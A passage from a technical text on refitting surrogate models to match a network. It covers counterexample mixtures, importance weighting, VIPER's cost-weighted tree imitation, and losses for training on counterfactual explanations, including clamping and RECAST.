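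The number of general examples in the training mixture also mattered. On a separate test of whether objects are present, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 93.2 before training. With no general examples it fell to 78.6, and the model answered yes to 65% of the questions, up from 44%. With 3,000 general examples the score was 91.2, and with 12,000 it was 93.0. All three runs corrected between 83% and 84% of the held-out failures. Each mixture was run only once, and the run without general examples was also half as long. Qi and Wang also adjusted an existing model without access to its original training data, which a global refit would keep.

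### When the learner misses the best fit

The switching rule assumes that the learner finds the surrogate with the lowest average error. If the learner doesn't, adding counterexamples can worsen agreement on typical inputs, even when a perfect fit exists and data are plentiful. Lee and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to correct programs that sort short lists.

Before correction, the sorting networks failed on an average of 11 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Lists of six identical values were a known weak point; one program, given six 3s, changed the first to a 1. Lee and colleagues retrained with 45% of the examples built to contain many repeated values. In all five runs, the networks then sorted every list of six identical values correctly, but the average number of failures rose to 47.8.

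Smaller shares of these examples were no safer, averaging 101.4 failures at 15% and 229.8 at 30%, with individual runs ranging from 16 to 579. Because the five runs varied so much, the averages are weak evidence of which share is best, but they do show that correcting the known counterexamples did not predict the total number of failures.

The training method is a more likely cause of the result than the network's capacity. One later network of the same size classified every possible input correctly, so capacity can't explain the result. Training adjusts a version of the network that can blend several options for each choice, then gradually forces it to settle on one. The resulting network may be far from the best available, and its accuracy can fall late in training.

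Lee and colleagues' analysis also suggested that repeated difficult lists had displaced distinct ordinary lists from the training set. When they kept a base of distinct ordinary lists and mixed in difficult ones, the average number of failures fell to 15.0 with a 30% share of difficult lists and 11.6 with a 50% share, which is about where it had been before any correction. When refitting a surrogate, it is therefore better to add counterexamples to the full set of typical inputs than to hold the size of the training set fixed.

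## Reweighting the augmented data

If every typical input stays in the training data, the skew that counterexamples cause can be corrected without deleting anything. The usual method is to give each training point a weight, which sets how much an error on that point counts. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing which errors the refitted surrogate should avoid.

### Importance weights

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, dealt with models that learn from one distribution of inputs and meet another in use. Covariate shift, as *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) defines it, means that the distribution of inputs changes while the output for any given input follows the same rule. Counterexamples fit this definition exactly, because the original model labels everything. The correction multiplies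 the error on each training point by an importance weight,

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $p$ is the distribution of typical inputs and $q$ that of the training data. The factor $q$ cancels when one averages over the training data, so the weighted share of errors is an unbiased estimate of disagreement on typical inputs.

If counterexamples from a distribution $c$ make up a share $s$ of the training data, then

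$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{(1-s)\,p(x)+s\,c(x)}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

The bound holds because $c(x)$ can't be negative. When half the data are counterexamples, no weight exceeds 2. Inputs that the search often finds get small weights, and inputs that never occur in typical use get a weight of zero.

Large weights are a problem because they make the fit depend on a few points. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted points that would give the same precision. For $n$ training points, it is $n$ divided by the average of $w^2$ over the training data. That average equals the average of $w$ over typical inputs, which is at most $1/(1-s)$. The effective sample size is therefore at least $(1-s)n$, the number of typical points. By this measure, using exact weights is never worse than discarding the counterexamples.

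This protection is lost if the typical data are gone. Suppose typical inputs are uniform from 0 to 1, but 95% of the training points lie between 0 and 0.2. The other 5% have to represent 80% of typical inputs, so each gets a weight of 16. A thousand of these training points are then about as informative as 78 typical ones. If the search never visited some region, reweighting cannot make up for the missing data.

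The weights also have to be estimated, which is hard with many features. According to *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), ignoring a relevant shift biases the fit, and weighting for an irrelevant one makes the fit less accurate.

One way to estimate weights with little computation is to divide the inputs into regions and scale each region's total weight to its typical share. This gives misleading weights if the search keeps only disagreements. In the pocket example, the region from 0.09 to 0.13 is twice as wide as the pocket. Of 1,000 typical points, 40 fall in this region, half with each output. If the search adds 200 counterexamples, all with output 1, each of the 240 points gets a weight of one sixth to keep the total at 40. Points with output 1 then have a total weight of about 36.7, and the others about 3.3. An exception covering the whole region therefore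 looks like a large improvement, although it creates as many disagreements as it repairs. Keeping every input that the search labelled in the region, including those on which the two models agreed, avoids this problem, provided the search sampled the region evenly.

### Removing the skew brings the error back

Suppose the weights are exact. The surrogate has a single threshold, and the training data are 1,000 evenly spaced typical points, 20 of them in the pocket, plus $k$ counterexamples from the pocket. Relative to points elsewhere, each pocket point gets the weight

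$$\frac{20}{20+k}.$$

The pocket's total weight is then 20 however large $k$ is. Errors have a total weight of 20 with the threshold at 0.5 and 380 with the threshold at 0.10. With 2,000 counterexamples, the unweighted refit had moved the threshold to 0.10 and cut agreement on typical inputs to 62%. The weighted refit moves it back to 0.5 and restores agreement to 98%, but gets all 2,000 counterexamples wrong.

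By design, the weights make the refit minimise disagreement on typical inputs, which the first surrogate had already done as well as one threshold can. For any surrogate of fixed capacity, fully correcting the skew undoes the correction of the error, given enough typical data and a learner that finds the best fit.

Partial weights don't necessarily produce a compromise either. The table shows the results for three total weights on the pocket, each using the same 2,000 counterexamples.

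| Total weight of pocket points | One threshold | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (skew fully corrected) | 98% typical agreement, pocket wrong | 98%, pocket wrong |
| 200 | 98%, pocket wrong | 90%, pocket right |
| 2,020 (no correction) | 62%, pocket right | 90%, pocket right |

With one threshold, changing the weight only switches between two possible surrogates. A surrogate with more capacity usually has more intermediate options.

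Weighted counterexamples are still useful when typical data are scarce. A small random sample may contain no points from the pocket, and then making an exception there won't improve the fit, even for a surrogate with three thresholds. More labelled points also make estimates in rare regions more precise. With 40 random points between 0.09 and 0.13, the estimated share with output 1 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Adding another 400 random points from that region reduces it to about 2.4. The weights keep the region from counting for more than its share of typical inputs.

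Weights also let the person fitting the surrogate decide how much the counterexamples should matter. The refit can minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\Pr_{x\sim p}[g(x)\ne f(x)]+\lambda\,\Pr_{x\sim c}[g(x)\ne f(x)]$$

for any chosen $\lambda$, by giving each typical point the weight $(1-\lambda)/(1-s)$ and each counterexample the weight $\lambda/s$. Without weights, $\lambda$ equals $s$, which depends on how long someone happened to run the search. Setting $\lambda=0$ ignores the counterexamples. With one threshold, the pocket example switches when $\lambda$ passes about 26%, the switching point found earlier. A bank that wants a surrogate for everyday decisions should probably keep $\lambda$ small. An auditor looking for unusual refusals might accept the two-threshold surrogate that gets the pocket right and agrees on 90% of typical inputs.

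### Mixing ratios, caps and near-duplicates

A fixed mixing ratio has nearly the same effect without calculating any weights. Each refit draws a set share of its training data, for example 10%, from the stored counterexamples and the rest from typical inputs, however many counterexamples have accumulated. The ratio serves the same purpose as $\lambda$, and the influence of each stored counterexample falls as the store grows. In the pocket example, a ratio of 10% never moves the single threshold, but a ratio of 30% moves it at the first refit. A fixed ratio therefore prevents the accumulation of counterexamples from eventually moving the threshold, but the user still has to choose the ratio.

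A looser method is to cap the counterexamples' share of the data. The refit uses all of them if they fit under the cap and a random selection otherwise. If the learner finds the surrogate with the fewest training errors, a 5% cap limits the loss of agreement on the typical training points to 5/95, or about 5.3 percentage points. Sampling leaves some labelled points unused. Keeping all the counterexamples and reducing their weights gives them the same total influence and preserves more detail about where the original model's output changes.

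Neither method distinguishes a hundred different errors from one error found a hundred times, but a rule against near-duplicates does. If counterexamples must be at least 0.001 apart, the pocket has room for only about 20, far too few to move the threshold. The pocket's influence then depends on its width instead of the number of searches that ended there.

Distance is a poor guide when there are many features, though. Two loan applicants may expose the same mistake but differ in a dozen unrelated features. If the surrogate is a tree, limiting the number of counterexamples from each leaf may work better. But a refit can change the leaves, and one leaf can contain several unrelated errors.

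Mixing general examples with corrections worked well for Qi and Wang's retrained vision model, but that model had billions of parameters and could probably fit both. In a small tree, changing the ratio of general examples to corrections only changes which errors remain.

### When weights stop mattering

Weights can have no effect on a surrogate large enough to fit every training point. If it makes no errors, its weighted total error is zero whatever the weights are. According to *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021), Shimodaira had already warned that weights can have no effect when the model can represent the truth.

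Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training neural networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They used 5,000 photographs of each and weighted the two classes by ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the number of images that the unregularised networks classified as dogs showed no clear relation to the weights.

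The networks also learned similar boundaries. Byrd and Lipton trained networks from nine random starts for each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each weighting. On average, 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image, compared with 78% of networks that shared a weighting but had different random starts. Voting smooths out some random variation, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but even extreme weights seem to have mattered little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading effect on these images.

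The reason is easiest to see with a linear classifier on data that a straight boundary can separate. Training with logistic loss gradually turns the boundary towards the one with the widest margin, which is the greatest distance to the nearest training points. That boundary depends only on where the points are, so giving a point a weight of 3, which is equivalent to including it three times, doesn't move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops the theory for both linear models and neural networks. For a surrogate of this kind, a counterexample in a new place can change the fit, but repeating it or raising its weight eventually makes no difference.

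Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, compared with the three or four passes people usually make for this task.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the early effect with a network that learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without loss weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, the common from the rare by step 150, and the two rare ones only at step 183. With loss weights, it made all three distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the loss weights change the order of learning but not the final result.

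Byrd and Lipton found that penalising large coefficients restored part of the effect of weighting examples, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not. The size of the penalty partly determines how much the example weights matter, and there is no obvious way to choose it for that purpose. Removing examples of one class changed the networks' predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. For a network used as a surrogate, changing the mixture of training data may therefore be more reliable than changing the example weights.

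Wang and colleagues blame the loss function. Under a loss that falls exponentially with the margin, a point with weight 256 needs a margin only about 5.5 units larger to balance a point with weight 1, because the natural logarithm of 256 is about 5.5. That difference becomes negligible as all the margins grow. If the loss falls as one over the margin, the heavier point needs a margin 16 times as large, and that ratio stays the same as the margins grow. Reweighting with losses of this second kind improved test accuracy by up to 9% over reweighted cross-entropy, the standard loss.

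The best weights for such models can differ from the textbook ratio. In one setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, a class that was ten times rarer in training than in use needed a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) likewise found that weights work when one retrains only a network's last layer, but that the best weights depend on the number of parameters relative to the amount of data.

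Readable surrogates usually have limited capacity, and Byrd and Lipton note that weights have well-known benefits for low-capacity models that can't represent the truth. A tree with a depth cap, for example, has to make errors somewhere, and the weights help determine where. A tree with unbounded depth can normally fit every training point, so it has no such errors to move. Weights can still change which split a greedy learner chooses first, and therefore the tree's outputs between training points, but this may not improve agreement on typical inputs.

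### VIPER: weighting by the cost of an error

The best-known weighting scheme for tree surrogates comes from VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani and colleagues that imitates a network that plays a game or controls a machine. VIPER weights each input by how much harm a wrong action could do there, regardless of how typical the input is.

An input in this setting is a state, such as the positions of the ball and paddles. Let $V(x)$ be the total future reward if the network plays on from state $x$, and $Q(x,a)$ the total if the player first takes action $a$ and the network then takes over. The weight is

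$$\omega(x)=V(x)-\min_a Q(x,a),$$

the loss from the worst possible action. If the ball is far away and every action leads to the same score, the weight is zero. If one wrong move loses the point, the weight is large.

VIPER adds this weight to dataset aggregation. Before each refit, it draws a new training set from all the labelled states collected so far, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. An ordinary greedy learner then fits the next tree to that set.

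Drawing a new training set has the same effect on average as weighting the loss, and it works with any tree learner. If a network outputs only a probability for each action and no estimate of future reward, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$.

The argument for weighting examples by how much reward a mistake would lose is that a surrogate can agree with the original player more often and still score lower. Bastani and colleagues prove this with a family of simple games. In one of them, a player has 30 moves and starts in the middle of a corridor whose squares run from −9 to 9. Going down from square −8 earns 30 points, reaching square 9 earns 29.5, and reaching the left end earns nothing. The best player walks left to square −8 and goes down. A surrogate that always goes left matches this player on every move but one, but it walks past square −8 and scores 0. One that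 always goes right disagrees on nine of its ten moves and scores 29.5.

At state $x$, the surrogate's action gives up $V(x)-Q(x,g(x))$ in reward. This loss, averaged over the states the surrogate reaches and multiplied by the number of moves $T$, equals exactly the reward lost by replacing the network. In general, as the corridor and $T$ grow, the first surrogate's disagreement shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ while its average loss per move stays constant. The reverse is true for the second surrogate.

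VIPER's resampling weight is cruder because it is based on the worst action instead of the one the surrogate would take. In the corridor game, trying to go down where there is no way down ends the game, so almost every square has some move that forfeits the whole prize. The weights are therefore nearly equal along the corridor, and resampling alone would still favour the surrogate that always goes left.

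The weight appeared to work very well in practice. Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with unweighted aggregation on *Pong*, capping tree depth at values from 4 to 16. The table gives the size of the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score in *Pong* | VIPER | Unweighted aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

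They suggest that VIPER's trees are smaller because the trees concentrate on critical states. The smaller size also made the perfect tree quicker to analyse. Checking how far a state could change without altering the tree's action took under three seconds, compared with 36 to 40 for the unweighted tree.

None of this measures agreement with the network on typical inputs, which VIPER is not designed to achieve. A state that comes up constantly but has little effect on the score gets almost no weight, so the tree may act quite differently from the network there. This is fine for someone who wants a small tree that plays well, but it is a drawback for someone who reads the tree to learn what the network usually does.

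### Later tests of VIPER's weighting

Later experiments mostly failed to reproduce the advantage. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compared weighted and unweighted aggregation on simple control tasks and Atari games, including the original *Pong*. Trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well under both methods.

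Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also found little difference. They introduced SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning, and compared it with both kinds of imitation. Each figure below is the average reward over five trainings with five test runs each, and higher is better.

| Task | Depth 5, unweighted | Depth 5, VIPER | Depth 8, unweighted | Depth 8, VIPER |
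|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 446 | 457 | 476 | 480 |
| Acrobot | −97 | −77 | −75 | −75 |
| LunarLander | −197 | −200 | −150 | −169 |

On five small maze tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the two methods were within 0.003 of each other in every comparison except one at depth 5, where VIPER scored 0.651 and the other method scored 0.583. Marton and colleagues also point out that VIPER's original perfect result on CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, came from an easier version that lasts 200 steps instead of 500.

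Kohler and colleagues suggest three reasons for the conflicting results on *Pong*. The network's estimates of future reward may have been poor, their trees could compare two features in a single test, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The second difference could matter a lot, because trees that could test only single features never came close to the network's score on their Atari games. A single test of whether the ball is above the paddle, for example, may replace many tests in Bastani and colleagues' trees. The trees would then waste less capacity, leaving less for weighting to save.

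The quality of the reward estimates is an even better candidate. Bastani and colleagues imitated a deep Q-network, which learns $Q$ directly. Kohler and colleagues' Atari networks, like Marton and colleagues', were trained with PPO, which learns action probabilities. For such networks, the weight normally comes from the logarithms of those probabilities and measures how much more probable the most likely action is than the least likely one. That difference can be large even when the choice of action hardly affects the score.

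The formula in Kohler and colleagues' paper also differs from VIPER's in subtracting the worst action's value from the average value over all actions instead of from $V(x)$. Suppose there are six actions, as in Atari *Pong*, and a good one is worth 10 points more than a bad one. VIPER's weight is 10 whether one action is bad or five are. The averaged version gives about 8.3 when only one action is bad and 1.7 when only one is good. It therefore gives little weight to states with a single safe move, which are among the states where VIPER's accuracy matters most.

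A second, larger study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that the source of the values matters. It used VIPER's own formula and deep Q-networks on four Atari games, and this time weighted aggregation did better than unweighted. The evidence is thin, with five runs of each method and results pooled over trees, linear models and small networks. The earlier study also found no gain on simple control tasks when imitating deep Q-networks, although some of those networks had not finished learning. The weighting probably helps when the reward estimates are good and the tree has limited capacity, but no experiment has varied the two separately.

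Accurate estimates of $Q$ do not guarantee a good tree. Vos and Verwer gave VIPER exact values of $Q$ on 13 small problems and limited the trees to three questions deep. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible play scores 1, VIPER scored 0.19 on the largest version of a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes. A tree of the same depth, optimised directly for reward, scored 0.68. VIPER had used part of its tree for the right side of the lake, which the best player often crosses but the small tree never reaches. VIPER's weight is calculated as if the network takes over after a mistake, but in use the tree has to keep playing.

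## Counterexamples near the decision boundary and losses that treat them differently

Weights change how much a training point counts, but not what the learner infers from its position. Position matters when most of the added points lie close to the original model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

Many searches for counterexamples are designed to end near the decision boundary. *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from an ordinary image and tracks the original network's score for the present class minus its score for another. This difference is zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. The search alters the image to reduce the difference, takes smaller steps as the difference nears zero, and stops at the first negative value, just across the boundary.

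Random searches also tend to find counterexamples near the boundary once the surrogate is roughly right. In an earlier example, the surrogate's threshold was 0.46 and the original's was 0.50, so every counterexample lies within 0.04 of the original's boundary. A search for the largest possible disagreement may instead return mere outliers, according to *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2021).

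### Counterfactual explanations

Most research on these points concerns counterfactual explanations. The counterfactual explanation of an input $x$ is the nearest input to which the original model gives a different output:

$$x'=\arg\min_{z}\,d(x,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(z)\neq f(x),$$

where $d$ measures distance. For a refused loan applicant, it might be the same application with $10,000 more income. Lenders usually explain refusals and not approvals, so an outsider who collects these explanations gets points from only one side of the boundary.

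Counterfactuals, like counterexamples, are labeled with the original model's output. But they are found without using the surrogate, so the two models may agree on them. If the original's threshold is 0.50, the counterfactual of the input 0.30 is 0.50. A surrogate with its threshold at 0.55 misclassifies that point, so the point is also a counterexample, while a surrogate with its threshold at 0.46 classifies it correctly.

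Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020, *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*) trained surrogates on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary labelled points. The surrogates had high agreement with the target models even with few queries, and later work uses the method as a baseline.

### How correct points move the boundary

Suppose the original model outputs 1 for inputs of 0.5 or more and 0 for smaller inputs. The training inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with output 0, and 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with output 1. A learner that sets its threshold as far as possible from the training points chooses 0.55, midway between 0.3 and 0.8. The surrogate then agrees with the original on 95% of inputs between 0 and 1.

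The three inputs with output 0 all have the same counterfactual, 0.5. Adding it with its correct label, 1, moves the threshold to 0.4, midway between 0.3 and 0.5, and agreement falls to 90%. One threshold can represent this original exactly, so the drop isn't due to limited capacity. An importance weight on the new point wouldn't move the midpoint.

Training a surrogate on counterfactuals can move its boundary away from the original's, which *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) calls decision boundary shift. Counterfactuals lie next to the original's boundary, while randomly chosen inputs may lie far from it, and the surrogate places its boundary midway between the two. A different random sample moves the surrogate's boundary, so the surrogate is also unstable. Asking for counterfactuals that the original classifies with more confidence barely helps, because a trained network's confidence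 rises so steeply that even a point classified with 90% confidence can lie close to the boundary.

More data shrinks the shift. With ten random inputs on each side of 0.5, the surrogate loses an average of about 2.3 percentage points of agreement when it treats one-sided counterfactuals as ordinary points, and about 2.2 when it is trained without them. Although the counterfactuals mark the boundary exactly, on average they don't improve this learner's agreement and only put all its errors on the same side.

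*DualCF* addresses this by also asking for the counterfactual of each counterfactual. In the example this might be 0.499, with output 0, so the threshold must fall between 0.499 and 0.5. For a linear original, one such pair recovers the whole boundary, because the midpoint lies on it and the difference between the two points gives its direction. An outsider may be unable to get the second point, but people fitting surrogates can usually query the original freely and so find both.

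### The clamping loss

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, designed a loss for people who have only one side. Let $\hat p$ be the surrogate's probability of output 1 at a training point. For an ordinary point with label $y$, the loss is standard cross-entropy,

$$L(\hat p,y)=-y\ln\hat p-(1-y)\ln(1-\hat p).$$

For a counterfactual, it is

$$\begin{cases}L(\hat p,k)-h(k)&\text{if }\hat p\le k,\\[2pt] 0&\text{if }\hat p>k,\end{cases}$$

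with $k$ usually set to 0.5. The first line pulls the surrogate's probability up towards $k$. The term $h(k)$ is the value of $L(\hat p,k)$ at $\hat p=k$, and subtracting it makes the penalty fall smoothly to zero there. The second line removes the penalty for any counterfactual that the surrogate already places on the correct side. Setting $k=1$ restores ordinary training.

The table compares the penalties at a counterfactual. The last column is for a plain label of 0.5, with the same constant subtracted.

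| Surrogate's probability of output 1 | Ordinary label 1 | Clamping | Plain label 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.51 |

An ordinary label of 1 keeps raising the surrogate's probability at a counterfactual after it reaches 0.5, which moves the surrogate's boundary away from that point. Clamping stops raising it at 0.5 because the original network's probability there is normally only a little higher. It still allows higher probabilities, since some counterfactuals lie well inside the output-1 region. A label of 0.5 would pull the surrogate's boundary towards those points, and it did worse than clamping in Dissanayake and Dutta's tests.

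In the one-dimensional example, clamping requires a threshold no higher than 0.5, so the threshold moves from 0.55 to 0.5 and agreement reaches 100%. Clamping can only lower the threshold. If the lowest ordinary point with output 1 were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the midpoint would be 0.45, and clamping would leave the threshold there.

Dissanayake and Dutta compared the two kinds of training on four datasets, using 400 queries and averaging the results over 100 runs. The originals and the surrogates were small neural networks of the same design. Each entry gives the percentage agreement and its spread.

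| Dataset | Test inputs, ordinary | Test inputs, clamping | Uniform inputs, ordinary | Uniform inputs, clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91 ± 3.2 | 94 ± 3.2 | 84 ± 3.2 | 91 ± 3.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 92 ± 3.2 | 96 ± 2.0 | 94 ± 1.7 | 96 ± 2.0 |
| DCCC (credit-card default) | 89 ± 8.9 | 99 ± 0.9 | 95 ± 2.2 | 96 ± 1.4 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 91 ± 4.7 | 96 ± 2.2 | 92 ± 2.8 | 94 ± 2.4 |

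On DCCC, clamping raised agreement by ten points and cut the spread to about a tenth, as one would expect if the boundary learned in ordinary training depended heavily on the sample. However, only 6,636 of the 30,000 clients defaulted, and Dissanayake and Dutta discarded most of the others to balance the classes, so the test inputs aren't quite typical.

Clamping did not always help on uniform inputs. When the surrogate had an extra hidden layer, agreement on DCCC averaged 95% with or without clamping, but the spread was 11.8 with clamping and 2.2 without. On COMPAS, with 100 queries and a surrogate larger than the original, clamping raised agreement on test inputs from 84% to 91% but lowered it on uniform inputs from 94% to 85%.

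The effect of clamping also depended on how the counterfactuals were generated. On HELOC, clamping reduced uniform agreement from 87% to 85% with ROAR, a generator that looks for counterfactuals that stay valid if the original model changes. With C-CHVAE, which uses a generative network to keep counterfactuals realistic, agreement fell from 85% to 78% at 200 queries. Both generators tend to return points well inside the output-1 region, where a target of 0.5 discards most of the information in the label. On test inputs, clamping still did better with both generators.

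Counterfactuals from the second side of the decision boundary can help more than the clamping loss. With 100 queries on HELOC, a surrogate trained with the clamping loss on one-sided counterfactuals agreed with the network on 90% of test inputs, while ordinary training on two-sided counterfactuals reached 94%. A version of *DualCF* that also kept the starting inputs reached 97%, and using the clamping loss on the same data reached 98%.

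### RECAST

*RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of overshooting. It is unsafe to treat a counterfactual as either an ordinary example or a boundary point if its distance from the boundary is unknown. The method instead treats it as partly representative of both classes.

For each class $c$, the method builds a prototype $Q_c$, a cloud of 50 points that minimises

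$$(1-\lambda_c)\,W_2^2(Q_c,P_c)+\lambda_c\,W_2^2(Q_c,P_{\mathrm{cf}}).$$

Here $P_c$ is the set of ordinary points in the class and $P_{\mathrm{cf}}$ is the set of counterfactuals. The squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one set into the other. The weight $\lambda_c$ depends on how far the counterfactuals lie from each class, and equals one third when they are equally far from both. A new input gets the class of the nearer prototype.

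In the one-dimensional example, the prototypes centre on about 0.32 and 0.79, and the threshold falls at about 0.556. Agreement is 94.4%, compared with 90% from ordinary training and 95% from ignoring the counterfactuals. An earlier version of the method, from *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), also penalised prototypes that were not equally far from the counterfactuals. The 2026 method omits this penalty, which would put the threshold at 0.5 in this example if it were strong enough.

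The squared distance from an input to a prototype equals the squared distance to the prototype's centre plus a constant that depends on its spread. The boundary where two such distances are compared is therefore always flat, so a RECAST surrogate is a linear rule even when the original model's boundary is curved. This low capacity probably helps when data are scarce.

The next table shows each surrogate's agreement with the neural network it imitates, averaged over ten runs. Each surrogate was trained on 100 labelled inputs per class, plus counterfactuals for one class.

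| Dataset | Ordinary training | Clamping | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.1% | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| COMPAS | 41.5% | 76.5% | 85.5% |
| HELOC | 42.7% | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| California Housing | 45.9% | 71.6% | 71.2% |

RECAST also scored highest on all four datasets when the original was a logistic regression or a decision tree. But the competing methods did strangely badly. On three datasets, ordinary training agreed with the original less than half the time, which is worse than always giving the more common of the original's two outputs. On HELOC, Dissanayake and Dutta had reported 92% agreement for clamping and 88% for ordinary training, with 100 queries and networks of the same sizes. Zhao and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their surrogates scaling and encoding inputs differently from the original. Someone who has the original model normally knows how it does this, so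 Dissanayake and Dutta's figures are probably the better guide for them.

RECAST's clearest advantage is that its agreement depends less on which generator produced the counterfactuals. Across five generators on Adult Income, its agreement stayed between 91.0% and 92.3%, while clamping ranged from 73.5% to 90.3%. Ordinary training had the highest single score, 93.3%, but fell as low as 35.7%.

The 2025 version reported 93% to 94% agreement at 300 queries, against 87% to 90% for clamping. Those comparisons deserve little weight. Its figures for ordinary training at 500 queries are identical, including the spreads, to those Dissanayake and Dutta published for 400 queries and a different kind of original model. For both competing methods, every average also falls by exactly two points and every spread rises by exactly 0.3 with each 100 fewer queries. Separate runs would rarely produce results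 that regular.

Counterfactuals stop giving an advantage once there are enough ordinary labels. On Adult Income, a decision tree trained without any counterfactuals caught up with RECAST at about 1,000 labelled inputs per class, which is a small number for anyone who can query the original model at will.

### Matching the original's probabilities

If the original model reports probabilities, the surrogate can learn those directly, and a point just across the boundary then has a target such as 0.52 instead of 1. Heo and colleagues added a separate loss for such points when training small image classifiers to imitate a larger one. On a standard set of small photographs, it raised the smallest classifier's accuracy from 86.66% to 87.32% and also raised two measures of similarity between the models' boundaries. They had to reduce its weight to zero by three quarters of the way through training,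 because keeping the loss until the end hurt performance.

*Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason why points near the boundary are useful. In logistic regression, the information a point provides about the coefficients is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the original's probability. This is 0.25 on the boundary and about 0.01 where the original gives one class a probability of 99%, so one boundary point can provide as much information as about 25 such confident points. In the paper's experiments with language models, replacing half of a very small training set with counterfactuals of the other half improved the imitation. With eight examples of film reviews, one method gained more than ten points.

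Training a surrogate on points near the decision boundary can make it worse if those points are not paired with similar ones that have a different answer. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) trained small language models to imitate a larger one at answering questions about a passage. Choosing examples on which the larger model was nearly undecided made the imitation worse. Pairing each example with a minimally edited passage that changed the answer improved it. On one benchmark, this pairing raised exact-match scores by almost nine points over training on the same number of unedited examples.

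### Using these points with trees and rule lists

Clamping assumes that the marked points lie near the boundary, but a counterexample search can return points far from it. If the original gives its output a probability of 0.99 at such a point, requiring only 0.5 from the surrogate is too weak. A few more queries solve this by repeatedly testing the midpoint between the counterexample and a nearby input with the other output, as when finding the edges of a patch's scope. This produces a close, correctly labelled pair, with one point on each side of the boundary.

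Clamping also needs a surrogate whose probabilities can change gradually during training. Dissanayake and Dutta's theorem assumes that the two models' probabilities match at every counterfactual and that neither changes faster than some rate, $\gamma_f$ for the original and $\gamma_g$ for the surrogate. At any boundary point within a distance $\delta$ of a counterfactual, the probabilities then differ by at most $(\gamma_f+\gamma_g)\delta$. A decision tree has no such rate because its probability is constant within a leaf and jumps at the edge. Dissanayake and Dutta name decision trees as a case the theory may not cover, and all the surrogates they trained with clamping were neural networks.

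A tree learner could imitate a label of 0.5 by including each counterfactual twice, once with each output, and giving each copy half weight. This achieves little in the one-dimensional example, because a split midway between training points can't fall at the point 0.5. The two best splits, at 0.4 and 0.65, score the same, so agreement would be 90% or 85%, depending on how the learner breaks ties.

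Pairs suit trees and rule lists much better, because the split falls between the two points without any change to the loss. With several features, it helps if the two points differ in only one. If they differ slightly in income, age and debt, the learner can separate them on any of the three and may pick one that is irrelevant to the network's decision. Searching along one feature at a time avoids this.

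Khouna and colleagues used boundary points to reconstruct tree ensembles exactly, but those ensembles, like the surrogate tree, split on one feature at a time. A neural network's boundary is usually slanted or curved. If the network approves applicants whose income exceeds three times their debt, pairs of points on either side of the boundary give different income thresholds at different debt levels, and a tree of limited depth can use only a few of them.

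## Combining patches with refits and testing the result

Even a good refit of a small tree usually leaves errors that patches could correct. One can refit first and then patch the remaining errors, or patch each error as it turns up and refit once the patches accumulate.

### Refitting first

In the pocket example, a refit puts the single threshold at 0.5, and an exception from 0.10 to 0.12 then corrects the only remaining errors. Because the exception sets the output throughout the pocket, later refits can leave out every training point there, which keeps even 2,000 counterexamples from the pocket from skewing the threshold.

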